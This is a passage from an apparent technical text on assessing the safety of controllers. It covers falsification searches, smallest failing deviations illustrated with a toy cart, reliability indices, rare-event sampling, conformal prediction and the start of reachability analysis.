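An engineer often needs to know how large a change will make a controller fail. For the cart, a few lines of algebra give the answer. For a robot or an aircraft, the engineer has to search for failures in simulation, and the search needs a number that measures how close each run came to failing.

### Turning a requirement into a margin

Signal temporal logic is a form of temporal logic whose basic statements are inequalities. Operators such as "and", "not", "always" and "eventually" combine them, and time windows limit when they apply. Suppose the cart has to stay within its limit for four steps and also come within 10 centimetres of the centre by step 3:

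always[0,4] (|x| ≤ 0.3) and eventually[0,3] (|x| ≤ 0.1).

Each operator has a rule for the requirement margin. The margin of an inequality is the amount to spare, here 0.3 − |x| or 0.1 − |x|. "Not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest margin in its window, because one bad moment breaks the requirement. "Eventually" takes the largest, because one good moment is enough. "And" takes the smaller of its two parts. For the cart's nominal run, this gives:

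| Step | Position x | Distance inside 0.3 | Distance inside 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2500 | 0.0500 | −0.1500 |
| 1 | 0.1550 | 0.1450 | −0.0550 |
| 2 | 0.1090 | 0.1910 | −0.0090 |
| 3 | 0.0722 | 0.2278 | 0.0278 |
| 4 | 0.0428 | 0.2572 | Outside the window |

The "always" part has a margin of 0.0500 and the "eventually" part 0.0278, so the whole requirement has a margin of 0.0278.

These rules ignore units when comparing numbers. If a car must keep its speed below 120 and its engine below 4,750 revolutions per minute, a run with 10 to spare on speed and 300 on the engine has a margin of 10. If the engine then turns 250 revolutions per minute faster, the margin is still 10, so a search that relies on it can't detect that the engine is close to its limit. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) call this the scale problem in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, which covers an annual competition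 between search tools.

### Falsification and the smallest deviation

Falsification is the search for a run that breaks a requirement. A program picks a starting state and a series of inputs, simulates the run, computes the margin and uses it to choose the next attempt. It stops when the margin is negative.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate this with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search sets seven throttle values and three brake values, spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds, a margin of +0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, a margin of −0.21.

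Ordinary falsification leaves the system itself unchanged. To find out how much change the system can take, let Γ(δ) be the lowest margin of any run when the system has deviation δ from its nominal point. The smallest-deviation problem is then to

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to Γ(δ) < 0.

Zhang and colleagues focus on the smallest deviation that causes failure because they expect small deviations to be more common than large ones, and because nobody designs a controller to withstand arbitrarily large ones.

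### The cart's nearest failure

Suppose the cart's motor weakens while its sensor offset grows. The engineer counts the loss of gain in steps of 0.2 and the extra offset in steps of 0.05. With gain b and offset e, the cart comes to rest 3be/(3b − 1) from the centre, so it eventually fails when

e > 0.3 − 0.1/b.

The limits for each factor alone, a gain of 0.4 and an offset of 0.2, are 0.6/0.2 = 3.0 and 0.15/0.05 = 3.0 steps away. For combined changes, let g be the number of steps by which the gain has fallen and h the number by which the offset has risen. Substituting b = 1 − 0.2g and e = 0.05 + 0.05h turns the failure boundary into

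(5 − g)(5 − h) = 10.

The point on this curve nearest to the nominal point has g = h = 5 − √10 = 1.84. It is √(1.84² + 1.84²) = 2.60 away and corresponds to a gain of about 0.63 and an offset of about 0.14.

The cart fails with a gain of 0.6 and an offset of 0.15, where each factor is two steps from nominal and the combined distance is 2.83. An engineer who tested one factor at a time would miss this failure and might conclude that the cart tolerates every deviation shorter than 3.0. A short test could miss it too, because a cart that starts at 0.25 first crosses the limit at step 32.

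The answer depends on how the engineer scales the factors. In the next table, the offset steps stay at 0.05 and only the size of a gain step changes.

| Size of a gain step | Gain alone | Offset alone | Both | Nearest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.18 | b = 0.42, e = 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.60 | b = 0.63, e = 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.93 | b = 0.93, e = 0.19 |

The nearest failure is almost entirely a motor fault in the first row and almost entirely a sensor fault in the last, although the cart is the same.

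The distance to the nearest failure also depends on how the two deviations are combined. If they are added, the distance is 3.0, and testing one factor at a time gives the right answer. Using the larger deviation instead, which suits parts that can both drift to their limits at once, reduces the distance to 1.84.

### A search inside a search

An ordinary falsifier could look for small failing deviations by adding the distance to the margin and minimising the total. The trouble is that the two goals conflict. The cart's nominal point would score 0.05 + 0, and its nearest failure 0 + 2.60, so minimising the plain sum would lead straight back to the nominal point. Zhang and colleagues instead use two layers:

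1. The outer search proposes a batch of deviations, such as several combinations of wind and gravity.
2. For each deviation, the program sets up a simulator with those values.
3. The inner search tries different runs in that simulator and returns the lowest margin it finds.
4. The program scores the deviation by its distance and margin, and updates the best result so far.
5. The outer search uses the scores to propose the next batch, until the simulation budget runs out.

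In the main experiments, both layers use CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes that distribution towards the candidates that scored best.

Sometimes two deviations have nearly the same margin, so the margin gives the outer search little guidance. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compare the worst run under each deviation with the worst run at the nominal point. They write the two runs as vectors a and a₀ and compute their cosine similarity, a·a₀/(‖a‖‖a₀‖), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They reason that a controller overfits to its training conditions, so a run very different from the nominal one may be a sign that failure is near.

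In CarRun, for example, a simulated car drives between two boundaries. The nominal point has a turn multiplier of 20 and a speed multiplier of 0.5.

| Turn multiplier | Speed multiplier | Distance | Lowest margin | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.566 | 0.409 | 0.190 | 0.130 | 0.900 |
| 15.136 | 0.447 | 0.184 | 0.125 | 0.995 |

The margins slightly favour searching near the second deviation, but the similarities favour the first. Which deviation is nearer also depends on how the changes are scaled. The published distances are consistent with dividing changes in the turn multiplier by about 30 and changes in the speed multiplier by about 0.6. Dividing the turn changes by 20 instead would make the first deviation nearer, at a distance of 0.23 compared with 0.26 for the second.

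### Results on six systems

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six simulated systems. The one-layer and two-layer searches each had 10,000 simulations per run, which the two-layer search split into 100 simulations for each of 100 deviations. The table shows the smallest deviation that caused failure in three runs of each method.

| System | What could deviate | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with similarity |
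|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Cart mass, pole mass, pole length, push force | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| LunarLander | Wind, turbulence, gravity | None found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| CarCircle | Force, speed and steering multipliers | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| CarRun | Speed and steering multipliers | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Vehicle mass, acceleration limits of the car ahead | Not possible | 0.110 | 0.138 |
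| Water tank | Inflow and outflow rates | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The methods differ most clearly on LunarLander, where a controller has to land a spacecraft upright and near its target. The one-layer search found no failure in 30,000 simulations, although one existed very close to the nominal point. The similarity measure improved the result on four systems and worsened it on the other two. With only three runs per method, a difference as small as that between 0.161 and 0.156 could easily be due to chance.

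The number of failures found is a poor measure of how well such a search works. On the water tank, the one-layer search found 300 failures and the basic two-layer search found 54, but the smallest deviation that caused a failure was about the same size in both. The two-layer search does more of its testing close to the boundary between safety and failure, where many deviations are safe.

All these distances are upper limits on the smallest deviation that causes failure. A failing run shows that the simulated system can fail at that distance, but a nearer failure may exist. The inner search can also miss a failing run in its 100 attempts and wrongly mark a deviation as safe.

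### Larger searches, and working from the safe side

In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched over 25 quantities at once, including object positions, camera pose, lighting and colours. They tested three vision-language-action models on ten LIBERO tasks, with four runs in each candidate environment. The models completed 96 to 98 percent of the standard tasks but only 28 to 77 percent in the environments the searches found.

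Zhao and colleagues kept environments in which a model failed in some of the four runs but not all of them, so the results lie near the edge of what the model can do. They were not looking for the nearest failure. Sampling evenly across the whole range worked badly for the weaker models. For one of them, 3,200 runs produced no such environment, because the changes were so large that the model always failed. A search that rewarded only failure found many such environments, but they clustered around a few configurations. Adding a reward for variety, measured by the model's internal activations, spread them out.

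However, four runs is a small sample. A model that succeeds 98 percent of the time has an 8 percent chance of failing at least once in four runs, so some of these environments may be no harder than the standard tasks.

Other researchers calculate how much change a system can tolerate. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) computes how wrong a model of the sensors can be before the controller's expected reward falls by more than a set amount. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) defines the tolerance of a discrete-state system as the set of unplanned transitions under which it stays safe. Both methods need an explicit model of the system, while the two-layer search needs only a simulator.

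### Mapping the boundary for a taxiing aircraft

The nearest failure is a single point on the failure boundary, and an engineer may want to see the rest. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* (He, Yu and colleagues) describes SYSAI, a NASA tool that maps the boundary. SYSAI fits a surrogate model to the runs so far, chooses the next run on the predicted boundary, and refits. The resulting map is detailed near the boundary and rough elsewhere.

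SYSAI was applied to a system that steers an aircraft along a runway in a flight simulator. A network estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line using images from a camera on the wing, and a simple conventional controller steers based on those estimates. SYSAI varied the camera's brightness and contrast and recorded how far the aircraft strayed. The boundary between good and bad settings was curved, so separate limits on brightness and contrast would not describe it well. In most of the failed runs, the aircraft veered left onto the grass.

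The time of day mattered too. The network had trained on images from 9 a.m., and the system did well until about 1 p.m., when part of the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway and the success rate dropped sharply. In another test, He and colleagues covered part of the image with a black square 10 pixels wide, to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. In most positions the square made little difference, but near the horizon or the front wheel it greatly increased the steering error. A maintenance team could use a map of these effects to decide which parts of the lens to check most carefully. The paper doesn't compare SYSAI with an ordinary grid of tests, so it is unclear how many simulations the tool saves.

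### Finding which inputs caused a failure

One of the taxiing runs failed because the simulated aircraft ran out of fuel, which had nothing to do with the camera. An engineer who finds a failure therefore still has to work out which of the unusual conditions caused it.

Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, study this problem with simulated cars that crash on tracks with 10 to 14 obstacles. They define an explanation as a group of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track, while no smaller part of the group does. Fourteen obstacles form 16,384 possible groups, so they first rank the obstacles by a score called responsibility:

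responsibility = 1/(1 + d),

where d is the size of the smallest change that involves the obstacle and prevents the crash.

In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the collision, so an earlier method that only removed obstacles gave all five a score of 1. The new method, which moves obstacles by varying amounts, gave scores of 0.90, 0.66 and 0.55 to the three obstacles that made up the explanation, and 0.38 and 0.36 to the other two. In tests on 1,500 crashes, the new method generally needed fewer simulations than the earlier one to find an explanation.

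The scores are estimates from random changes, so an obstacle can get credit just because it moved at the same time as the one that mattered. The user also chooses how to measure d, which brings back the problem of scaling. For the cart that fails with a gain of 0.6 and an offset of 0.15, improving either one by a third of a step would prevent the failure. The motor and the sensor therefore contribute equally by this measure, but they would not with different step sizes.

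### When a search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search can be weak evidence that no failure exists. For the car that must stay below a speed of 120, holding the throttle fully open is enough to break the requirement. Yet in the 2026 competition, random sampling and two specialised tools, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, each made ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations and found no failure. A tool based on reinforcement learning found one in all ten attempts, after an average of 31 simulations. GLLMPro, which uses a language model to propose inputs, found one on its first simulation every time.

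Language models are not reliably better, though. The one used by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues needed the fewest simulations on 14 of 21 requirements, probably helped by input names such as "throttle". But on a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, the language model found a failure in only one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 simulations. Random sampling, with a limit of 1,500, found one in every attempt, after an average of 39 simulations.

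A steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network is a more worrying case. In 2025, a tool called FReaK found failures in all ten of its attempts, after an average of 45 simulations. FReaK did not enter in 2026, and no tool that tried the condenser that year found a failure. An assessor who saw only the 2026 results might take them as good evidence that the controller was safe.

Part-X, which also took part in the competition, estimates what share of the search space leads to failure, even when it finds no failures. For the steam condenser with freely chosen input shapes, its upper limit on that share was zero to the precision reported. FReaK may have used input shapes that Part-X did not consider, but that would not explain Part-X's result for a line of five cars that must keep their distance, where it found failures in nine of ten attempts and still reported an upper limit of zero.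 Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse these estimates in depth, and an assessor should not treat them as proof of safety.

A search can miss a failure because the failing region is small, because the margin gives no useful direction, or because the search can't produce the harmful input. More simulations help with the first problem but not necessarily with the other two. A practical check is to run the search on a system with a known failure, such as the cart. A search that doesn't find a failure close to 2.60 there is unlikely to do better on a robot with 25 factors.

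## Turning sensitivity into a probability of failure

The cart's nearest failure is 2.60 steps from its nominal point, where one step is 0.2 of motor gain or 5 centimetres of sensor offset. To calculate how often carts fail, the engineer must combine the failure boundary with the operating distribution.

### The reliability index

Suppose a factory runs a large fleet of carts. Every sensor has the nominal offset of 5 centimetres, and the motor gains follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. With that offset, a cart eventually leaves its limit if its gain is below 0.4. The reliability index β is the distance from the mean to the failure boundary, counted in standard deviations:

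β = (1 − 0.4)/0.2 = 3.

The failure probability is Φ(−β), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Here β = 3 and Φ(−3) = 0.00135, so about one cart in 740 fails.

Now suppose that wear lowers every gain by the same amount.

| Mean gain | β | Failure probability | Prediction from the slope at mean 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.00135 | 0.00135 |
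| 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.0062 | 0.0036 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.023 | 0.0058 |

A 20 percent loss of gain makes failure 17 times as likely. The last column shows the linear estimate from the derivative at the nominal point. There, the failure probability rises by φ(3)/0.2 = 0.022 per unit of lost gain, where φ is the normal density, so the estimated increase for a loss of 0.1 is 0.0022. The true increase is more than twice that, because the density at the boundary rises as the distribution moves towards it. It is safer to extrapolate β, which falls by exactly 0.5 for each 0.1 of lost gain, and then convert it to a probability.

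The relative change in failure probability is largest for very reliable systems. Moving the mean half a standard deviation closer to the boundary multiplies the failure probability by 4.6 if β starts at 3 and by 12 if it starts at 5.

### Several factors and a curved boundary

With several factors, the engineer first converts each to a variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. β is then the distance from the origin to the nearest failing point. The first-order reliability method, or FORM, replaces the failure boundary with a flat one that touches it at that point. TU Delft's *First-Order Reliability Method (FORM)* explains that the probability beyond a flat boundary is Φ(−β), as with a single variable.

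Engineers still use the method widely. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) applies it to soil slopes whose strength varies from place to place. Its reliability indices of 1.23, 1.24 and 1.13 correspond to failure probabilities of 10.9, 10.7 and 13.0 percent, all within the interval that random simulation gave. But failures this common are easy to check by simulation, and approximating the failure boundary as flat can be less accurate for rare failures.

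Suppose the cart's sensor offset also varies, with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.05. The two standard deviations now equal the steps in the earlier search, so β is 2.60 and the FORM estimate is 0.0047. Numerical integration over both distributions gives 0.0070, about 50% higher. The estimate is too low because the safe region is convex around the nearest failing point. The true boundary curves from FORM's flat boundary towards the origin, so FORM counts the failing carts between the two as safe.

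If the failing region is convex instead, FORM gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, as *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (2020) explains. *Marginal and total exceedance probabilities of environmental contours* (2020) likewise describes the approximation as conservative for a convex failing region but not for a concave one. FORM can also miss failures elsewhere because it uses only one nearest point. An assessor who receives a FORM estimate should therefore ask for some simulated runs on the supposedly safe side of the flat boundary.

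### Two bounds for a changed distribution

The wear example assumes that the gains stay normally distributed. Often an engineer knows only roughly how far conditions have moved, but a bound on sensitivity can still bound the failure probability. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the requirement margin (not of the network), which is the largest change in the margin per unit of change in the conditions.

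If every condition moves by at most d, no margin falls by more than L·d. Any cart that fails now must therefore have had a margin below L·d before, so

new failure probability ≤ old probability of a margin below L·d.

For the fleet, the margin is the gain to spare, b − 0.4. It falls by exactly as much as the gain does, so L = 1. If no motor's gain falls by more than 0.1, the probability of failure is at most the original probability of a gain below 0.5, which is Φ(−2.5) = 0.0062. The probability of failure equals this bound when every motor's gain falls by exactly 0.1.

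The bound depends heavily on the choice of margin. An engineer might instead use the distance to spare when the cart is at rest. Near the boundary, lowering the gain by 0.01 reduces this distance by 3.75 centimetres, so L is 3.75 metres per unit of gain and L·d is 37.5 centimetres. No cart has that much to spare on a track with a 30-centimetre limit, so the bound is 1 and therefore uninformative.

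Sometimes the engineer knows only the average shift. The Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average movement that turns the old distribution into the new one. Pick any threshold t above zero. A cart that fails now either had a margin below t before or has lost at least t. Losing t takes a movement of at least t/L, and at most a share L·W/t of the carts can have moved that far, or the average would exceed W. Therefore

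new failure probability ≤ old probability of a margin below t + L·W/t.

With W = 0.1, the best choice of t is about 0.34. The two terms are then 0.10 and 0.29, so the bound is 0.39, which is nearly useless compared with the 0.0062 for even wear. A tighter derivation would not help much, because the same average loss can come from very uneven wear. If the weakest 28 percent of motors lost just enough gain to reach 0.4 and the others lost none, the average loss would also be 0.1. A maintenance record of the largest loss is therefore far more useful than a record of the average.

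A general result by Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, leads to both bounds. It allows most conditions to move by at most ε while a share ρ moves anywhere at all. Applied to margins, it gives

new failure probability ≤ old probability of a margin below L·ε + ρ.

This form suits maintenance data. If 99 percent of the motors have lost at most 0.1 and nothing is known about the rest, the bound is 0.0062 + 0.01, or about 0.016.

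### Estimating rare failures by simulation

For most systems, the engineer has no formula for the failure boundary and must estimate the failure probability from simulated runs. Plain Monte Carlo sampling draws conditions from the operating distribution and counts the failures. With a true probability p and n runs, the relative standard error is √((1 − p)/(np)). Estimating the cart's failure probability of 0.00135 with a relative standard error of 10 percent takes about 74,000 runs. Estimating a probability of about 10⁻ᵏ takes more than 10ᵏ⁺² runs, according to *Reliability analysis of high-dimensional models using low-rank tensor approximations* (2016).

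Importance sampling produces failures more often than they would normally occur, then corrects for the difference. The engineer could draw the cart's gains from a normal distribution centred on 0.4 instead of 1, so that half the runs fail. Each failing run is weighted by the ratio of its gain's true density to the density used for sampling. This weight is 0.011 for a gain of exactly 0.4 and 0.0025 for a gain of 0.3. Safe runs count as zero, and the average over all runs estimates the original failure probability. A relative error of 10 percent now takes about 340 runs.

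That works because the failure boundary of the cart is already known. For a more complex system, the program has to learn where to sample. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a neural network to choose disturbances based on the system's current state. It tests this method on four simulated systems, mostly with rule-based controllers, whose failure probabilities were between 2 and 7 in 100,000. The table shows the average size of the relative error with 50,000 runs.

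| System | Plain Monte Carlo | Simpler importance sampling | State-dependent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with torque disturbances | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 74% | 113% | 9% |

Delecki and colleagues estimated the true values from 10 million plain simulations. For the pendulum, these produced about 196 failures, which gives the estimate an uncertainty of 7 percent, so the 6 percent error is as small as this comparison can show.

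The simpler method chose disturbances without regard to the system's state, and on the pendulum it found only the falls to one side. Its estimates were about half the true value but varied little over ten trials, so an assessor could easily trust them. Plain Monte Carlo is much noisier, but it is not biased towards one kind of failure.

Importance sampling can further reduce the number of simulation runs if the engineer samples a surrogate, the fast approximate model used earlier for variance indices. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) does this for computationally intensive aviation simulations, but an error in the surrogate's failure boundary carries over into the estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses the method to certify sets of starting states, and explores adaptively to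 reach critical regions that ordinary operation would seldom visit.

Subset simulation splits a rare failure into a series of more common events. For the cart, these could be a gain below 0.744, a gain below 0.535 among those carts, and a gain below 0.4 among the carts that remain. Their probabilities multiply to give the answer:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.135 = 0.00135.

After each stage, the program makes small random changes to the runs that met the stage's condition and keeps the changed runs that still meet it. Getting the error down to 10 percent would take about 7,300 runs if all runs within a stage were independent. In practice it takes more, because many runs are slightly altered copies of each other. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), which combines subset simulation with importance sampling, warns that too few samples per stage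 can make the estimate very inaccurate.

Extreme-value methods extrapolate from the worst runs. In *Certifiable Robot Design Optimization using Differentiable Programming*, Dawson and Fan (2022) simulated a wheeled robot in 1,000 blocks of 1,000 runs and kept the largest position error from each block. They fitted a distribution to these maxima, with a shape parameter that indicates whether the error has an upper limit. The parameter was slightly positive, so they could not conclude that a limit exists, but they estimated with 97 percent confidence that the largest error would be at most 0.21 metres.

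The same method can estimate sensitivity. Dawson and Fan compared pairs of simulations with different friction, in which two robots pushed a box along paths planned by a neural network. They estimated, again at 97 percent confidence, that the cost changes by at most 0.63 per unit of friction coefficient. A change of 0.1 in friction could therefore alter the cost by up to 0.063, about two-thirds of the average cost of 0.096. Dawson and Fan acknowledge that the method needs many samples to capture rare events. If a failure has a different cause from the worst runs in the sample, the fitted curve does not account for it.

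### What a series of successes proves

Real tests of a well-designed system often produce no failures. If the failure probability is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. To show that the cart's failure probability is at most 0.00135, the factory would need about 2,220 tests without a failure.

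A fleet that only just meets the target has a 5 percent chance of passing such a test. To have an even chance, a fleet needs a true failure probability of about a quarter of the target. Targets for rare catastrophic failures are even harder to verify, because showing that a vehicle fails less than once in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours of driving without a failure.

The rule also requires independent tests, so the factory has to test 2,220 different carts drawn from the fleet in use, instead of one cart 2,220 times. If all the tested carts are new, the result doesn't cover worn ones.

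### Operating profiles

An operating profile divides use into situations and gives the share of each. The overall failure probability is the average of the situations' failure probabilities, weighted by their shares. Suppose the fleet contains new carts with a mean gain of 1.0, older carts with 0.9 and the oldest with 0.8.

| Fleet | New | Older | Old | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
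| Regular replacement | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.0049 |
| Late replacement | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.0119 |

In the first fleet, the old carts are a tenth of the total but cause almost half the failures. Replacing motors later makes failure 2.4 times as likely.

The same approach can use measurements of a network's sensitivity. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) do this for image classifiers in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how robust the network is in each, and weight each estimate by how often inputs from that cell occur. This gives a probability of misclassification per input. For a controller, the engineer still has to work out which misclassifications cause the closed loop to fail.

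In *CUBICS* (August 2026), Herd, Kelly and Trapp present a method that estimates performance separately for each situation and updates the estimates as data arrive. They apply it to a network that detects people in road images. Recall is the share of people present that the network finds.

| Situation | People in the images | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 0.653 |
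| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 0.650 |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 0.581 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 0.250 |

The estimate starts from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so 5 detections out of 22 give (5 + 1)/(22 + 2) = 0.25. The data contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the network missed it, so the estimate for that case is 1/3 instead of zero, with high uncertainty.

The overall recall of 0.653 barely reflects the poor result in fog because foggy dawns and dusks make up less than 0.1 percent of the data. In a coastal town where a tenth of pedestrian encounters happen at foggy dawns or dusks, overall recall would be about 0.61. Herd and colleagues also calculated an overall estimate that accounts for the sparse data in rare situations and the uncertain share of each situation. This estimate was also 0.653, but with 21 times the uncertainty.

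The foggy result may already be good evidence of a weakness, though Herd and colleagues treat it mainly as a reason to collect more data or restrict use. With only 22 people, the recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.44, but even 0.44 is far below 0.65. This range assumes the 22 sightings are independent, but several could come from the same image.

The method has other limits. It assumes a fixed failure rate within each situation and never discounts old data, so it reacts slowly if performance drifts. Adding conditions quickly multiplies the number of situations, many of which will have hardly any data. The method also leaves out any situation that nobody defined. If the software mistakes a clear day for fog, the easy detections from that day make the estimate for fog too optimistic, especially where data are scarce.

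### From a network's errors to a system's failures

Missing a pedestrian in one image doesn't necessarily cause a collision, because the network may detect the person in the next image. Predicting the reliability of the whole system therefore requires a model of what happens after each error.

One such model is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) use one to model a robot that travels between waypoints while a network predicts possible collisions. They measure the network's error rates on test data and put them into the chain. A program then looks for controllers that complete the journey without a collision at least 90 percent of the time.

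For example, suppose a robot passes ten waypoints, has a 5 percent chance of being on a collision course at each, and collides if the network fails to detect this. At least 90 percent of journeys succeed if the chance of a collision at each waypoint is at most 1.05 percent, so the network may miss up to 21 percent of collision courses. If a dirty lens doubles the miss rate to 42 percent, the success rate falls to 81 percent. An engineer who has measured how the miss rate depends on dirt can therefore calculate how dirty the lens may get before the success rate drops below 90 percent.

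Calinescu and colleagues also use sensitivity during operation. One of their checks tests whether small changes to the current input would alter the network's answer. They found that answers passing more checks are more accurate, so the controller can act on those and be more cautious about the rest. The error rates still come from test data, and they apply only if the data represent the actual operating conditions.

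*Evaluating Architectural Safeguards for Uncertain AI Black-Box Components* (Scheerer, 2023) uses a sensitivity model to link a network's uncertainty to factors such as brightness and contrast, then predicts the reliability of different software designs before anyone builds them. In a case study on automated driving, Scheerer checked that the predictions behaved plausibly. This check is useful for choosing between designs, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of predicted and observed failure rates would be.

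### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a limit that the next result has at most a chosen probability of exceeding, without assuming any particular distribution. For example, the factory could record where 99 carts come to rest and take the 95th smallest distance from the centre. Another cart from the same fleet then has at most a 5 percent chance of coming to rest farther out than that. The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the new cart could equally well have been any of the 100.

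Wear breaks this condition by lowering the motors' gains. With the original gains and a fixed offset, the limit would be about 9.9 centimetres. After the mean gain falls to 0.9, 13 percent of carts exceed that limit, and at 0.8, 26 percent do. If the factory allows in advance for a loss of up to 0.1 in every motor's gain, it has to raise the limit to 12.0 centimetres, and the 5 percent guarantee then holds for the drop to 0.9.

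Such allowances can make the limits too wide to be useful. To reduce this problem, *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) trains the model so that a shift has less effect on its prediction errors. On six datasets, this reduced the gap between target and actual coverage to 3.2 percent, with prediction sets 37 percent smaller on average than those of a worst-case method.

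In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction in a closed loop to steer a simulated vehicle past two moving obstacles. The planner avoided regions that should contain the obstacles' future positions at least 90 percent of the time. They then created ten new environments by changing the obstacles' speeds and destinations. When the vehicle planned its whole path at the start, regions based on the original data led to frequent safety violations. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where the regions were wrong, so feedback made up for some of the prediction error.

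The enlarged regions stayed close to the 90 percent target and kept the system almost perfectly safe in all ten environments. A generative model kept the regions from becoming too large by producing artificial prediction errors matched to the obstacles' sideways speed. The planner still needed an estimate of how much these artificial errors differed from the real ones. It also took up to half a second per step, while a simulated step lasted an eighth of a second, so the software would have to be faster to run at that rate.

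Conformal prediction also needs many runs to bound the probability of rare failures. With n calibration runs, the lowest upper bound it can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 0.00135 would take at least 740 runs, and the limit would then be close to the worst result among them.

### When the distribution itself is unknown

All these calculations depend on an operating distribution that is not known exactly. In the fleet example, if the factory estimates the standard deviation of 0.2 from 30 motors, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25. The failure probability is 0.00003 at 0.15 and 0.0082 at 0.25, which is more than 250 times higher.

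The normal shape of the distribution is also an assumption, and 30 motors provide almost no evidence about gains three standard deviations from the mean. An engineer who knows only the mean and the standard deviation can guarantee only that the failure probability is at most 1/(1 + β²), or 10 percent for β = 3. Thirty measurements seemed to establish what would otherwise take 2,220 successful tests because most of the information came from the assumed shape.

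Bayesian methods account for uncertainty in the mean and standard deviation by averaging the failure probability over all plausible values of both. With 30 motors and a standard neutral prior, this raises the probability from 0.00135 to about 0.0031. The calculation still assumes a normal distribution, and a more optimistic prior would give a lower figure.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for less. Instead of a complete prior, the assessor states one belief, for instance 80 percent confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.001. The method then uses the least favourable prior that agrees with this belief. If the requirement is a failure probability of at most 0.003, that prior puts 80 percent of the weight at exactly 0.001 and 20 percent just above 0.003. After n successful tests, the confidence that the system meets the requirement is at least

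0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.997ⁿ).

This reaches 95 percent after about 780 tests, compared with 1,000 under the zero-failure rule. With an initial confidence of 50 percent, it takes about 1,470. The method therefore works best when there is good evidence before the tests, such as a proof that the cart tolerates every gain above 0.4 together with measurements showing that few motors come near that limit. An assessor who can't justify much initial confidence is better off with the zero-failure rule.

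Even a cautious prior doesn't correct for testing under the wrong conditions. If the factory tests new carts and the fleet then wears to a mean gain of 0.8, failures will be 17 times as common as among the new carts. Retraining the controller raises a similar problem, because the earlier tests were of a different network.

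## Proving limits on the behaviour of the closed loop

A proof can cover every starting state and every deviation in a stated range, including those not tried in any test or search. Engineers prove limits on a closed loop in two main ways. Reachability analysis calculates where the system can go, usually over a fixed time, while a certificate shows that the system stays in a region forever.

### Following a set of states

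Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states instead of a single run:

1. Enclose all the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Compute a shape that contains every command the network could give for those states.
3. Compute a shape that contains every state the plant could move to next.
4. Check whether this shape touches the unsafe region.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new shape until the end of the chosen period.

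Each shape must contain every state the system can reach, but it may also contain unreachable states. If no shape touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for the whole period. If one does, the result is "unknown", because the overlap may consist entirely of unreachable states.

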